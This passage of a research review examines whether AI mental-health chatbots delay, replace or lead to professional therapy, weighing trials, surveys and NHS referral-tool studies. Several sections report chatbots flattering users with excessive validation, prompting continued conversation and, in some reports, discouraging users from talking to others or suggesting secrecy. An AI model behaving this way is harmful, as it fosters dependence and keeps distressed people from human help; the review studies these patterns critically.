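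It is less clear whether the result applies to other people. Only about 1 in 400 people who saw the advertisements joined the trial. These women had clicked on an advertisement about their emotional well-being, completed several surveys and signed a pledge to take part. They had probably recognised that they needed help, and their answers about therapy suggest that many of them could get it. A little relief or encouragement may be enough to lead someone in that position to therapy. It may do much less for a person who has never considered therapy or can't afford it. The trial also excluded men, and women under 18 or over 50.

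Mindsurf also differs from the general-purpose chatbots that most people use for support. People have many more reasons to return to ChatGPT, and they may bring up their distress each time. The main worry about these chatbots is that people will come to rely on them for months or years. The typical woman in the trial stopped using Mindsurf after a few weeks, and so few were still active at six months that the trial provides little evidence about long-term use.

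### Other trials from 2026

The Mexican trial appears to be the only randomised trial of an AI chatbot so far that reports how many people attended therapy. Other recent trials have concentrated on symptoms. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or questionnaires only. They set out to measure depression, anxiety and well-being, though the same design could show whether a general-purpose chatbot affects therapy use differently from a purpose-built one. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports similar outcomes from a study in *JAMA Network Open*.

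Two other studies look more directly at why people do or don't seek treatment. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (2026) asked people who had never seen a mental health professional why they hadn't, and examined whether their reasons were related to how much they thought the Ash app could help them. A barrier that makes an app appealing may also keep people away from therapists after they have used it, so the answers can't show whether using Ash makes people more or less likely to start therapy.

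*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with students on two short messages that a chatbot could display. One gave assurances about privacy, and the other warned about the limits of AI compared with a professional. The students responded to written scenarios, and the researchers measured their intention to seek professional help. Operators could test the same messages with real users and count how many later attend an appointment.

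## Whether AI users postpone or drop professional care

No trial has yet measured how many users of general-purpose chatbots go on to see a therapist. The evidence on these users comes from interviews, diaries, Reddit posts and surveys. It shows fairly well how a chatbot could keep someone from treatment, but is much less informative about how often this happens.

### How relief could postpone treatment

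Distress comes and goes, and people are most likely to look for help when it is at its worst. If a chatbot eases each bad evening, the person may never feel bad enough to call a professional. They can put off treatment this way without ever deciding against it, even though every conversation may do some good.

Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 people in the UK who had been diagnosed with conditions such as depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder and used chatbots for support. One woman had turned to ChatGPT repeatedly after having a baby. She knew something was wrong and went over her symptoms with it, more to express her feelings than to find a solution. Her account doesn't show whether she would otherwise have called a doctor sooner. But depression after childbirth is treatable, and this kind of comfort could plausibly delay a diagnosis.

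The interviewees found chatbots useful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but said they would turn to humans for trauma or a suicidal crisis. This is reassuring about emergencies, as far as people can predict what they would do in one, but it is a very high threshold for seeking professional help. Someone with a PHQ-9 score of 16 has moderately severe depression and would probably benefit from treatment, yet she may never feel that she is in crisis.

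Relief can also make care unnecessary. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) reports that 20% of users in the Mental Health UK poll said AI had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis. If some of them are right, they may have needed less emergency care.

Someone with health anxiety asks a chatbot whether his headache could be a tumour, reads that it almost certainly isn't, and feels better. Because asking brought relief, he asks again when the next doubt comes, and he never finds out that the doubt would have faded without an answer. Therapists who treat anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder therefore try to reduce reassurance. He can keep asking a chatbot long after friends and relatives would have tired of the questions.

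In *Like a Therapist, But Not*, Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026) analysed 5,126 Reddit posts about using AI for emotional support or therapy and found descriptions of this pattern. People who used AI for reassurance or companionship wrote about it more negatively than people who used it to get organised or reflect on their lives.

A chatbot can make someone more anxious without keeping them from treatment. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One woman said that a chatbot's constant questions made her "spiral worse", and that a conversation with her therapist then resolved the problem. She already had a therapist, though, and someone without one might have kept asking the chatbot.

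One man in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT and spent hours at a time with it. When he cut back, he noticed something like withdrawal. He said the chatbot talked through his emotions with him, unlike therapists who label a problem, offer two or three quick tips and move on. A person used to unlimited patience may well find a therapist disappointing, particularly in the first few sessions.

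Vecchione and colleagues also cite an experiment in which prolonged exposure to flattering AI made people less satisfied with human company and less inclined to ask close friends and family for advice. They could then miss some of the encouragement that leads people to see a therapist.

Feeling close to a chatbot also seems to be a weak indicator that it is helping. Aghakhani and Rezapour measured how strongly features of a post were associated with a positive or negative view of AI, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). Help with a specific task, such as reflection or coping, scored 0.93, which is unsurprising because people who describe a tool as helpful tend to like it. An emotional bond with the AI scored only 0.12, and posts that combined a strong bond with a negative view often described dependence.

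**Products that reward continued use.** Chatbot conversations have no set end, unlike therapy sessions, which are followed by days in which the patient can try things out alone. Participants in the American study noticed that replies usually ended with another question, and one complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Vecchione and colleagues argue that companies profit from this engagement and so have little reason to discourage it. They point out that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained of excessive validation.

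The researchers acknowledge that they began with the view that existing rules for AI are inadequate. Their interviews are good evidence that some people find chatbots hard to leave, but not of why companies designed them that way. People can use chatbots outside appointment hours, so time spent with one doesn't necessarily reduce time in therapy. It would do so only if it made the person want therapy less.

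### What users say about therapy

In many of the interviews, therapy ended or became unavailable before the chatbot took on a larger role. The man with the romantic companion had stopped therapy because of the cost. Another participant in the American study couldn't afford therapy at $200, or at the lower rate offered by the online service BetterHelp. Others had lost their insurance or moved away from their therapist. Most participants had started using chatbots for work or study and gradually moved on to personal conversations without noticing. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that for most of them, the chatbot filled gaps in their support and did not replace what they had.

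The British interviews contain similar accounts. One woman turned to AI during a family conflict after learning she might wait four months or more for professional help. One man used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, alongside counselling and medication, although his counsellor wasn't happy about it. Another participant told ChatGPT things he had at first kept from his therapist. Telling a chatbot could prepare someone to raise a difficult subject in therapy, or make it easier to avoid.

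Some people use chatbots as part of their treatment. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025), an analysis of Reddit posts, found users who planned their next session with ChatGPT, practised therapy exercises with it, or discussed minor concerns with it to leave session time for major ones. These users might need fewer sessions, but they are still in care. Others use AI because they don't want to trouble anyone, the reason given in the title of *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of people with suicidal thoughts and other serious problems.

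Aghakhani and Rezapour of Drexel University offer the largest collection of such accounts. They used language models to find and classify relevant posts among 4.7 million from 47 mental health communities on Reddit, written between November 2022 and August 2025. About three-quarters of the 5,126 relevant posts did not compare AI with therapy. Of those that did, 639 described AI as worse, 478 as complementary and 163 as better. The posts that preferred AI typically came from people who had trouble getting professional care.

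The university's press release, *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*, emphasises that people see AI as a supplement to therapy, stating that for nearly all uses, more people described it as complementary than as better or worse. But "worse" was the most common verdict overall, which doesn't fit this description well. The classification is also imprecise. The researchers tested the models on 100 posts they had labelled themselves, and on comparisons with therapy the best model scored only 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

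Even perfect classification of the posts would not show how many people AI keeps from treatment. Someone can write that ChatGPT is worse than a therapist and still not see one. People who feel dependent on a chatbot have more reason to post about it than people who quietly stop looking for a therapist. Members of therapy forums are also more likely than most users to have been in therapy. Aghakhani and Rezapour caution that posts can't show what people do offline or how they change over time.

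The interview studies have a similar problem because they recruited only current users. People who tried a chatbot for a month and then found a therapist or recovered were unlikely to take part. The American study followed people over time, but only eight of them kept the four-week diary.

### A survey of people who have seen a professional

In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) asked AI users whether they had cut back on professional care. They surveyed 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 through an online panel in October 2025. The invitation mentioned mental health but not AI, so an interest in chatbots should not have affected who took part. About 35% of respondents used AI for their mental health at least one day in a typical week.

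Of these 638 users, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers asked them whether they had seen professionals more often, less often or about as often since they started using AI for support.

| Group | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Now seeing a professional | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
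| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Overall, twice as many people reported going less often as reported going more often. But among current clients, more reported increasing their visits than reducing them.

Much of the difference between current and past clients would appear even if AI drew no one out of therapy, because people who finish treatment become past clients and see a professional less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people are in therapy when they first try a chatbot, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone's care. Over the next year, 400 of them finish treatment as planned. In a survey at the end of the year, all 400 are past clients who see a professional less often than before, while most of the 600 current clients report no change.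 Past clients would therefore be far more likely to report a drop.

The opposite happens among current clients. Someone who started using AI in the spring and began therapy in the summer is in this group and will say that she goes more often. The 25.6% therefore doesn't show that AI encouraged people to get more care.

Individual answers from past clients are also hard to interpret. For someone who left therapy in 2019 and started using ChatGPT in 2025, "about the same" probably means no visits shortly before starting and none since. A fair test would also ask people who don't use AI how their visits changed over the same period, because some of them would report a drop when their course of therapy ended. Ueda and colleagues asked only AI users, and they describe the answers as perceived changes, not observed ones.

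### Heavy users

Clinicians are most likely to worry about heavy users. Ueda and colleagues defined heavy users as people who used AI for their mental health every day, for at least half an hour on five or six days a week, or for at least an hour on three or four days. Half of those who had ever seen a professional said they now went less often, about twice the share among other users. With only 83 people in the group, the true share could be from about 40% to 61%, but the difference from other users is too large to attribute to chance.

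A chatbot that replaced therapy would produce this pattern, with a larger effect on people who use it more. The pattern would also appear if people lost therapy first and then turned to a chatbot. Someone whose therapist retires, or whose insurance stops paying, may start using a chatbot every day because she has nobody to talk to. She would truthfully report seeing professionals less often since she began using AI.

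Attitudes offer some evidence but don't settle the question. Most groups rated help from human professionals well above help from AI. When asked to imagine having a mental health concern, heavy users rated the two about equally, at 5.3 for humans and 5.6 for AI on a seven-point scale. They thought no less of human professionals than other people did, so heavy use doesn't seem to go along with a dislike of therapists. But people who value therapists may still see less need to visit one if they consider the chatbot just as good.

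Of the 145 people who saw professionals less often, 63 had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety at the time of the survey, and 36 had thought about killing themselves at least sometimes in the past year. Their reduced care can't simply mean that they had recovered. Some may have lost access to treatment, and others may have left treatment that wasn't working. If AI did play a part, replacing professional care with it could be harmful in these cases.

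Ueda and colleagues also found that people with suicidal thoughts had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjusting for other characteristics. Any effect of heavy use on treatment would therefore fall disproportionately on people at high risk.

The survey provides almost no evidence on delays before a first appointment. The remaining 127 AI users had never seen a professional, so the researchers did not ask them about changes in their visits. These are the users whom easy AI support could have kept from seeking treatment, or might still lead to it.

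### Surveys of younger people

Wong (2026) reports in *More than 1 in 3 US young adults report using generative AI* that 34.1% of surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI chatbots for mental health support. This figure doesn't show whether users see professionals more or less often than non-users.

In two other American surveys, AI users had more contact with professionals. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), a national survey of people aged 12 to 21, found that the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice were 1.9 times as high among those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. Among adults, Ueda and colleagues found that the odds were 2.1 times as high for current clients as for people who had never seen a professional. These results make it unlikely that AI users are mainly people who avoid professionals,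 but they don't show whether the same people would have had more care without AI.

The English school survey by Okechukwu and colleagues is the only one of these studies that set out to classify AI as a substitute or a supplement. The researchers counted AI as a supplement if a student had used any other support in the past year, which nearly all AI users had. Economists use these terms differently. Under the survey's definition, a student who stopped seeing a school counsellor during the year because ChatGPT was easier would count as using AI as a supplement, as would one who used ChatGPT and once read a website about anxiety.

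About one in six of the AI users (16.5%) had used only online support, and 46.1% had used formal services. The survey doesn't show whether 46.1% is high or low, because that depends on how many equally distressed students who didn't use AI had used formal services.

Students who used AI were more likely than other students to be depressed or anxious, to have harmed themselves, to feel lonely often and to go short of food. Among the AI users, those who had ever harmed themselves had about twice the odds of wanting more support than they were getting. Okechukwu and colleagues suggest that AI may be filling a gap without closing it. This seems to fit the students' own reports, but the survey can't show whether AI made the gap larger or smaller.

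### How severity, cost and lost access produce the same patterns

If severely distressed people are more likely both to use AI and to see a therapist, AI can look as if it leads people to therapy even when it doesn't. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 200 are severely distressed. Half of these 200 use AI, and 40% see a therapist. Among the other 800, 20% use AI and 10% see a therapist. AI doesn't affect who sees a therapist in either group. A survey would find that about 22% of AI users see a therapist, compared with 14% of non-users, because a larger share of AI users are severely distressed.

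AI can appear to draw people away from therapy when they have lost access to it for other reasons. In another hypothetical group of 1,000 people in therapy, 100 lose their insurance and have to stop, and 60 of them turn to a chatbot. Of the 900 who continue, 180 also use one. In a survey, 25% of AI users would report seeing a therapist less often, compared with about 5% of non-users, even though AI again had no effect on anyone's therapy.

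Real populations contain both kinds of people, and the two patterns can cancel out, so a survey that finds no difference in professional care between users and non-users might miss a real effect in either direction. Statistical adjustment helps if researchers have measured the right things. Severity is fairly easy to measure with a questionnaire, but researchers rarely try to measure harder things, such as whether someone lost a therapist, how much a session would cost them, or how long they would have to wait.

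Like lost access, cost could lead people both to see professionals less and to use AI, because people who can't afford therapy have more reason to turn to it. The interviews include several such cases. But the survey by Ueda and colleagues provides little support for cost as the main explanation. Among AI users with household incomes below $40,000, 25% reported going to professionals less often, compared with 30% and 34% in the two middle income groups and 22% of those with $125,000 or more. Income is only a rough guide to what people pay for therapy, since a well-paid person may have insurance that covers none of it.

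People can also lose access to care for reasons other than money. Vecchione and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 60% of American therapists were not taking new patients, and an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in 2025. Someone whose therapist stops practising could spend two months with only a chatbot to talk to.

### When an AI app disappears

Studying an event that gives or removes access to AI for reasons unrelated to users' health would avoid many of these problems. The closest example so far is Ash's withdrawal from the British market in January 2026. If Ash had been keeping people from therapy, some of them would probably have seen a therapist after losing access to it.

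The company behind Ash emailed 7,415 former users in February and March, and 393 responded. *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)* reports where they had turned since:

- 40.4% had used general-purpose AI
- 33.7% had talked to friends, family or a partner
- 30.1% had not sought support
- 16.5% had turned to a private therapist or counsellor
- 14.9% had turned to NHS services

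People could choose several answers, so the share who had used a therapist, the NHS or both could be anywhere from 17% to 31%. When asked which source they relied on most, only 8.1% named a private therapist and 4.9% the NHS. The researchers conclude that losing Ash did not redirect people to human services.

The data do not fully support that conclusion. The survey had no question about what care people were using before Ash disappeared, so their use of professional care could have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Many users also replaced Ash with ChatGPT or something similar, so they did not really lose easy support. And a month or two is too short for many people to get an appointment, especially through the NHS.

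The sample is another weakness. Only 5.3% of those invited took part, and they had used Ash much more than the others, with a median of 10 sessions compared with 2. Most of the researchers worked for the company, which had an interest in showing that withdrawing Ash left people without support. They acknowledge this and suggest comparing former users with people in countries where an app remains available. Such a comparison could come much closer to showing whether an app displaces professional care if it included appointment records from before and after the withdrawal.

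### How much harm a delay does

Postponing treatment matters most if people get worse in the meantime or become harder to treat. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reports that in a survey of more than 14,000 people about NHS community mental health services, 42% said their mental health had deteriorated while they waited for care. Some of them would have got worse even with prompt treatment, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to answer. Still, with so many reports of deterioration, it is hard to assume that waiting is harmless.

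The link between longer periods without treatment and worse results later is best established for psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality. Those who go untreated for longer tend to have more severe symptoms afterwards and to recover less fully. Studies of depression often find a similar link, but the evidence is weaker.

At least part of this association has other causes. An illness that develops gradually over several years is harder to recognise than one that begins suddenly, and it may also be harder to treat, even if treated early. People who live alone or have little money often get help late, and the same circumstances make recovery harder. Differences in when patients enter a study can also mislead. If one patient enters a year after falling ill and another after five years, the second has had four more years to decline, so she may look worse at the start even if earlier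 treatment would have made no difference in the long run.

Trials avoid these problems by randomly choosing who waits. In the SilverCloud trial, about 29 of every 100 people who waited eight weeks were still ill but could have been well by then if they had started treatment right away. Those who waited then started treatment too, so the trial doesn't show whether the delay did lasting damage. But two extra months of depression are harmful in themselves, and for a student they may include final exams.

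A similar delay can be far more dangerous for someone with psychosis, a severe eating disorder or suicidal thoughts. Researchers know least about how chatbots affect whether and when these people get treatment. Purohit and Heuer did not interview anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and Vecchione and colleagues screened out people in acute distress. These exclusions protected participants or kept the interviews comparable, but they left these more dangerous delays almost unstudied.

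## How AI tools pass people on to human help

A hand-off occurs when a person moves from an AI system to human help. The system has to detect that the person needs more than it can offer and suggest help. The person then has to accept the suggestion, contact a service and attend an appointment. A general-purpose chatbot usually only suggests help, while a front-door tool, which serves as the entry point to a service, also contacts the service for the person.

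### Where people are lost

Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 chatbot users need professional care. The chatbot recognises this in 90% of cases and suggests help in 90% of the cases it recognises. Of the people who receive the suggestion, 30% accept it. Half of those contact a service, and 60% of those who make contact attend, so 73 people end up in care. A chatbot that recognised every case and always suggested help would raise the number to 90. With the original chatbot, if everyone who accepted a suggestion also made contact, 146 would attend.

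A general-purpose chatbot can detect only what users tell it. Research cited in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* found that language models responded appropriately to questions about suicide at very high and very low levels of risk, but differed from experts' judgment at levels in between. Chatbots may therefore detect an emergency more easily than a gradual decline, although a gradual decline leaves more time for therapy to help.

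**Suggestion and acceptance.** A chatbot may offer a crisis line to someone who needs weekly therapy, or recommend therapy to someone who already has it. Even a sensible suggestion may not persuade people. The same study asked 202 American adults who had used AI for emotional support why they had done so. Of these, 27.7% had not thought their concern serious enough for professional help, and 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant had nobody else to watch their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, during a hospital stay, a problem that a list of phone numbers would not solve.

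Figures on the contact stage come mainly from front-door tools. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, covers a referral chatbot called Wysa Digital Referral Assistant in a set of papers titled *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment* (2024). Where the chatbot was the only way to self-refer online, people completed the basic questions in 91.2% of referrals. In three case studies where services also offered an ordinary web form, completion ranged from 69.1% to 72.5%. Some people who abandoned the chatbot may still have referred themselves through the form.

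**Attendance.** Many people who make contact never start treatment. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) cites national figures for NHS Talking Therapies in 2021–22, when 31% of referrals dropped off the waiting list before treatment began. The first appointment is only an assessment, and 47% of patients then waited more than 28 days for their first treatment session.

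### Limbic Access and the number of referrals

An early large test of an AI hand-off involved Limbic Access, an intake tool that opens as a chat window on the website of an NHS Talking Therapies service. It first checks whether the person's age and family doctor's location make them eligible, then collects contact details and asks about symptoms, including through the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 questionnaires. The answers go into the patient's record for the clinician who carries out the assessment.

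People who use Limbic Access have already gone to a therapy service's website. The tool mainly helps them contact the service, although some users wrote that its questions had made them realise they needed treatment. It doesn't have to detect distress in a conversation about something else, or suggest therapy to someone who has never considered it.

A 2024 study by Habicht and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* covered about 129,400 patients at 28 English services, 14 of which had adopted Limbic Access. The researchers matched each of those 14 with a service that offered a web form and had received a similar number of referrals. They then compared referrals in the three months before and after each launch.

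| Patients | Change with Limbic Access | Change in matched services |
|---|---|---|
| All | +15% | +6% |
| Asian or Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black or Black British | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |

A service with 1,000 referrals a quarter would have received 1,150 with the chatbot and 1,060 without it, a difference of 90. The comparison covered referrals by every route, so people switching from the phone to the chatbot can't explain the difference. But some of the extra patients might have referred themselves a few months later anyway.

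Limbic's summary of the study, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, reports a 29% rise in referrals among ethnic minorities as a whole. The rise among non-binary patients is much larger but less precisely estimated. *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*, an independent 2026 review by Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, gives an odds ratio of 2.95 (95% confidence interval about 2.1 to 4.2). Non-binary people are also a small share of patients, so even a near-tripling may mean few extra referrals per service.

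The researchers looked for reasons in 42,332 comments that patients left after referring themselves. Patients mentioned convenience more than any other advantage. Bisexual patients and those from gender minorities were more likely than others to value the absence of a human, while Asian and Black patients more often wrote that they had realized through the process that they needed help. The comments came only from people who had completed a referral, so they exclude anyone the chatbot put off. In *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, an independent commentary published alongside the study, Sin (2024) points out that the web form involved no human either. She suggests that the chatbot instead gave people a sense of company as they answered a long list of difficult questions that many would otherwise have abandoned.

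The study was observational, and services chose whether to adopt Limbic Access. Those that did may also have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways, and matching on past referral numbers doesn't remove this difference. The confidence interval for the overall effect is narrow (an odds ratio of 1.08 to 1.13) because the study included many patients. But there were only 14 services on each side, so a few with unusual growth could have shifted the result.

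Most of the researchers worked for Limbic, which sells the tool. They used public NHS statistics, so the company had little influence over the data, but it could choose how to analyse them. A modest increase in referrals seems likely on this evidence, though its size is less certain.

Most referrals also do not lead to a course of treatment. Fleeman and colleagues report 1.83 million referrals to NHS Talking Therapies in 2023–24. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) reports that about 670,000 people a year have an assessment and then a course of treatment, or roughly 37 for every 100 referrals. At that rate, the 90 extra referrals in the example would lead to about 33 extra courses of treatment. The true number could be lower if people who refer themselves on impulse are less likely to attend, or higher if people who refer themselves are more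 motivated than those referred by a doctor.

Sin accepts that the chatbot got more people to complete the form but asks, "But to what end?" The study provides only limited evidence on this. Compared with the matched services, there was no detectable change in the share of referred patients who had an assessment. If that share really stayed the same, assessments rose along with referrals. But a comparison of so few services could easily miss a moderate drop.

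### Attendance, waits and recovery

Rollwage and colleagues followed patients further into treatment, using records from November 2021 to August 2022 at nine services run by one provider, Everyturn Mental Health. About a third of the 64,862 patients had come through Limbic Access. The rest had phoned, filled in a web form or come through a family doctor or another health service.

| Outcome | Limbic Access | Other routes |
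|---|---|---|
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Wait for first treatment session | 75.6 days | 80.6 days |
| Length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Reliably recovered, among those who finished treatment | 58.0% | 27.4% |

Direct booking may explain the shorter wait for assessment. Patients who answered all the clinical questions could book an assessment in the service's calendar, so nobody had to phone them to arrange it. Those who skipped some questions couldn't, and they waited 20.2 days. Direct booking also removes one point at which people can lose touch with a service. Even so, Limbic patients waited an average of two and a half months for treatment, only five days less than everyone else.

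Dropping out meant cancelling an appointment without booking another, so the difference in dropout is relevant to hand-offs. If Limbic Access caused the whole difference, it would keep about five more patients in every hundred. But people who seek out a service's website and complete a long chat are probably more committed than those whose doctor recommended therapy. They were also somewhat less ill. The researchers adjusted for severity, measured by each patient's assigned level of treatment, but had no information on motivation and no demographic details for patients who came by other routes.

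Such differences between patients probably explain much of the gap in recovery, since a better referral form seems unlikely to double the recovery rate. Rollwage and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the information that clinicians had before the assessment. Yet among Limbic patients who did not provide this information, 46.9% still recovered, compared with 27.4% of patients from other routes. Only 153 of these Limbic patients had finished treatment, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 55%, but even 39% is well above 27.4%. About two-thirds of the gap therefore seems to have some other cause.

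The researchers counter that recovery rates also rose across whole services that adopted the tool, compared with similar services that did not. Selection of patients within a service couldn't easily produce that pattern. But the rise was modest, and selection could still explain most of the very large difference between patients within a service.

According to NICE's papers, more people attended an assessment and treatment sessions after using Limbic Access than after referring themselves by other means, but neither of the two published comparative studies could adjust for other changes that services made when they introduced the tool. Fleeman and colleagues found no other published comparisons. In July 2025, NICE allowed services to use Limbic Access and the Wysa tool for three years while the companies collect better evidence. NICE expects no direct effect on patients' outcomes. It also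 noted a lack of evidence on people who can't get into the service or are referred elsewhere, so a hand-off could fail these people without anyone noticing.

These tools are nevertheless becoming a common way into treatment in England. Limbic claims to have served 45% of NHS Talking Therapies services and assessed over 500,000 patients. In February 2026, a health minister told Parliament that the government would create a digital front door for mental health care in the NHS App, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Services* (2026).

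### Support while people wait

An AI tool could also support people between referral and treatment. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a randomised trial in London of Wysa, a support chatbot from the maker of the referral assistant, for people waiting for NHS talking therapy. The researchers screened 2,161 patients and invited 625, of whom 99 agreed to take part. They randomised 76 and lost contact with 30. Depression scores changed by almost the same amount with the chatbot (2.62 points) as without it (2.59).

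With so few people left, the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit or a harm. Its main outcomes were symptoms, quality of life, safety and use of the app, so it did not test whether the chatbot made people more or less likely to attend their appointments. The low uptake partly reflects reluctance to join a trial, but it also suggests that many people who have asked for a therapist don't want a chatbot while they wait.

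A Canadian hospital programme used AI to assess patients and assigned them directly to online therapy with a human therapist. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative* reports that patients received their first therapy module within 2.6 weeks on average, and that those who needed an early psychiatric assessment had one within 6.7 weeks. The wait in the clinic's general stream fell from about seven months before the programme to two months by March 2024. The programme changed both the assessment and the treatment, and there was no comparison clinic, so the AI's share of the improvement is unknown.

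### Why a suggestion to see a professional may not be enough

General-purpose chatbots can't book appointments, so they can only suggest that people seek human help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* is one of the few studies that asked users what they did afterwards. The researchers, led by Vasudha Varadarajan of Carnegie Mellon University, recruited adults through an online panel. All had used AI for emotional support in the past year and had recently had either serious symptoms, such as suicidal thoughts, or symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed condition. About half (51.5%) had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both.

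Their reasons for turning to AI had more to do with other people than with access to care:

- 62.4% did not want to burden or worry another person
- 53.0% worried about judgment or misunderstanding
- 30.7% could not afford professional support
- 29.2% could not get professional support soon enough

Only 40.1% of participants had no one they trusted to talk to, so many knew someone they could have told and chose not to. These people may need a reason to believe that a friend or therapist would want to hear from them, rather than directions to a clinic.

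The ranking would probably look different among people without care, because someone who already has a therapist is unlikely to name cost or waiting lists as the main reason for using a chatbot. As the researchers acknowledge, the list also contained more reasons about relationships than about access.

Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support at least once to 89.1% of participants, and 80.3% of those participants thought AI should make such suggestions. Yet people who received them more often were about as likely as others to report contacting a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). The interval is wide enough that more frequent suggestions could still help substantially or do some harm.

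The association was clearer for suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer. People who received these suggestions more often had higher odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). These suggestions were also more closely associated with contacting a professional than suggestions of professional help were, perhaps because friends and relatives encouraged people to seek treatment.

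The association has other possible explanations, though. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned getting on with her, and a user who gets on with her sister is more likely to call her anyway. Chatbots may suggest professional help most often in the worst conversations, with people who find it hardest to act on the suggestion. And for the 49% of participants who were already in therapy, contacting a professional may just have meant going to their next session. Already being in therapy was the strongest predictor of contacting a professional (odds ratio 2.33).

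A randomised experiment could separate these explanations by varying which suggestion users see. The researchers propose ways a chatbot could do more than make a recommendation. It could help users choose someone they feel safe with, draft a short message to that person or practise saying something difficult. It could also ask what makes contact hard and explain what would happen next. The survey did not test any of these ideas.

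### Chatbot behaviour that keeps people talking

Some behaviours may work against a hand-off. The survey asked about 15 things a chatbot might do and whether AI had taken the place of support that participants would otherwise have sought from another person or a professional. Those who reported more of this substitution also reported more often that the chatbot had:

- acted like a human therapist (correlation 0.30)
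- encouraged them to continue talking with it (0.19)

These correlations are weak to moderate. In the first, therapist-like behaviour accounts for about 9% of the variation in substitution. The same two behaviours, along with promises of confidentiality, were also the most strongly associated with reliance on AI. Of the participants, 83.7% had seen a chatbot act like a therapist and 77.2% had seen one encourage them to keep talking. Fewer (14.4%) reported that a chatbot had discouraged them from talking to others or suggested keeping something secret.

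It isn't clear whether people began using ChatGPT in place of a therapist before or after it began acting like one. Someone without a therapist may ask ChatGPT to act like one, and would then report both the behaviour and the substitution. The researchers adjusted for distress and how often people used AI, but they surveyed people only once and relied on their memories of the past year. Nobody checked the conversations, and participants may disagree about what acting like a therapist means.

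Among people outside professional care, 81% agreed that AI replaced some support they would otherwise have sought, compared with 56% of those in care. The question covered support from anyone, not only professionals, so neither figure shows how many people skipped therapy. AI was the only source of mental health support used by 16.3% of participants (about 33 people), and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. They had the most to gain from being successfully connected to human help, but the survey can't show whether AI had replaced their other support or whether they already lacked it.

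### Crisis messages and direct connections

AI companies have concentrated on emergencies. In 2025, OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's links to crisis lines and introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, so that a parent can seek help. Anthropic added a banner with helplines that appears in Claude when software detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, but the user still has to contact the helpline.

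The companies' published results mostly concern what a chatbot writes. In OpenAI's October 2025 tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated model gave the kind of response the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77%. This is an improvement in detecting risk and suggesting help, but as in the example of 1,000 users, it may lead few additional people to get care if most drop out after the chatbot suggests it.

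A chatbot could avoid some of those losses by connecting people to a human directly, but users disagree about whether it should. In their survey, Varadarajan and her colleagues asked participants to rank six responses to someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. The most popular response was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

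People at higher risk were less keen on being passed on. The researchers compared how participants ranked the three responses that offered resources or a human with how they ranked the three that continued the conversation. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year placed the first set 1.30 ranks higher on average. The difference was 0.54 among those who had had such thoughts and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of risk, such as self-harm or a recent hospital stay. The people at highest risk therefore ranked the two approaches almost equally and were not opposed to human help.

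These answers were about an imagined crisis, and people may react differently in a real one. Someone who fears an involuntary hospital stay might stop confiding in a chatbot that could call for help without asking, while someone too exhausted to make a phone call might be glad that it did. More people might accept a direct connection if the chatbot asked first and explained who would answer and what they could do, though companies would need to test this with users.

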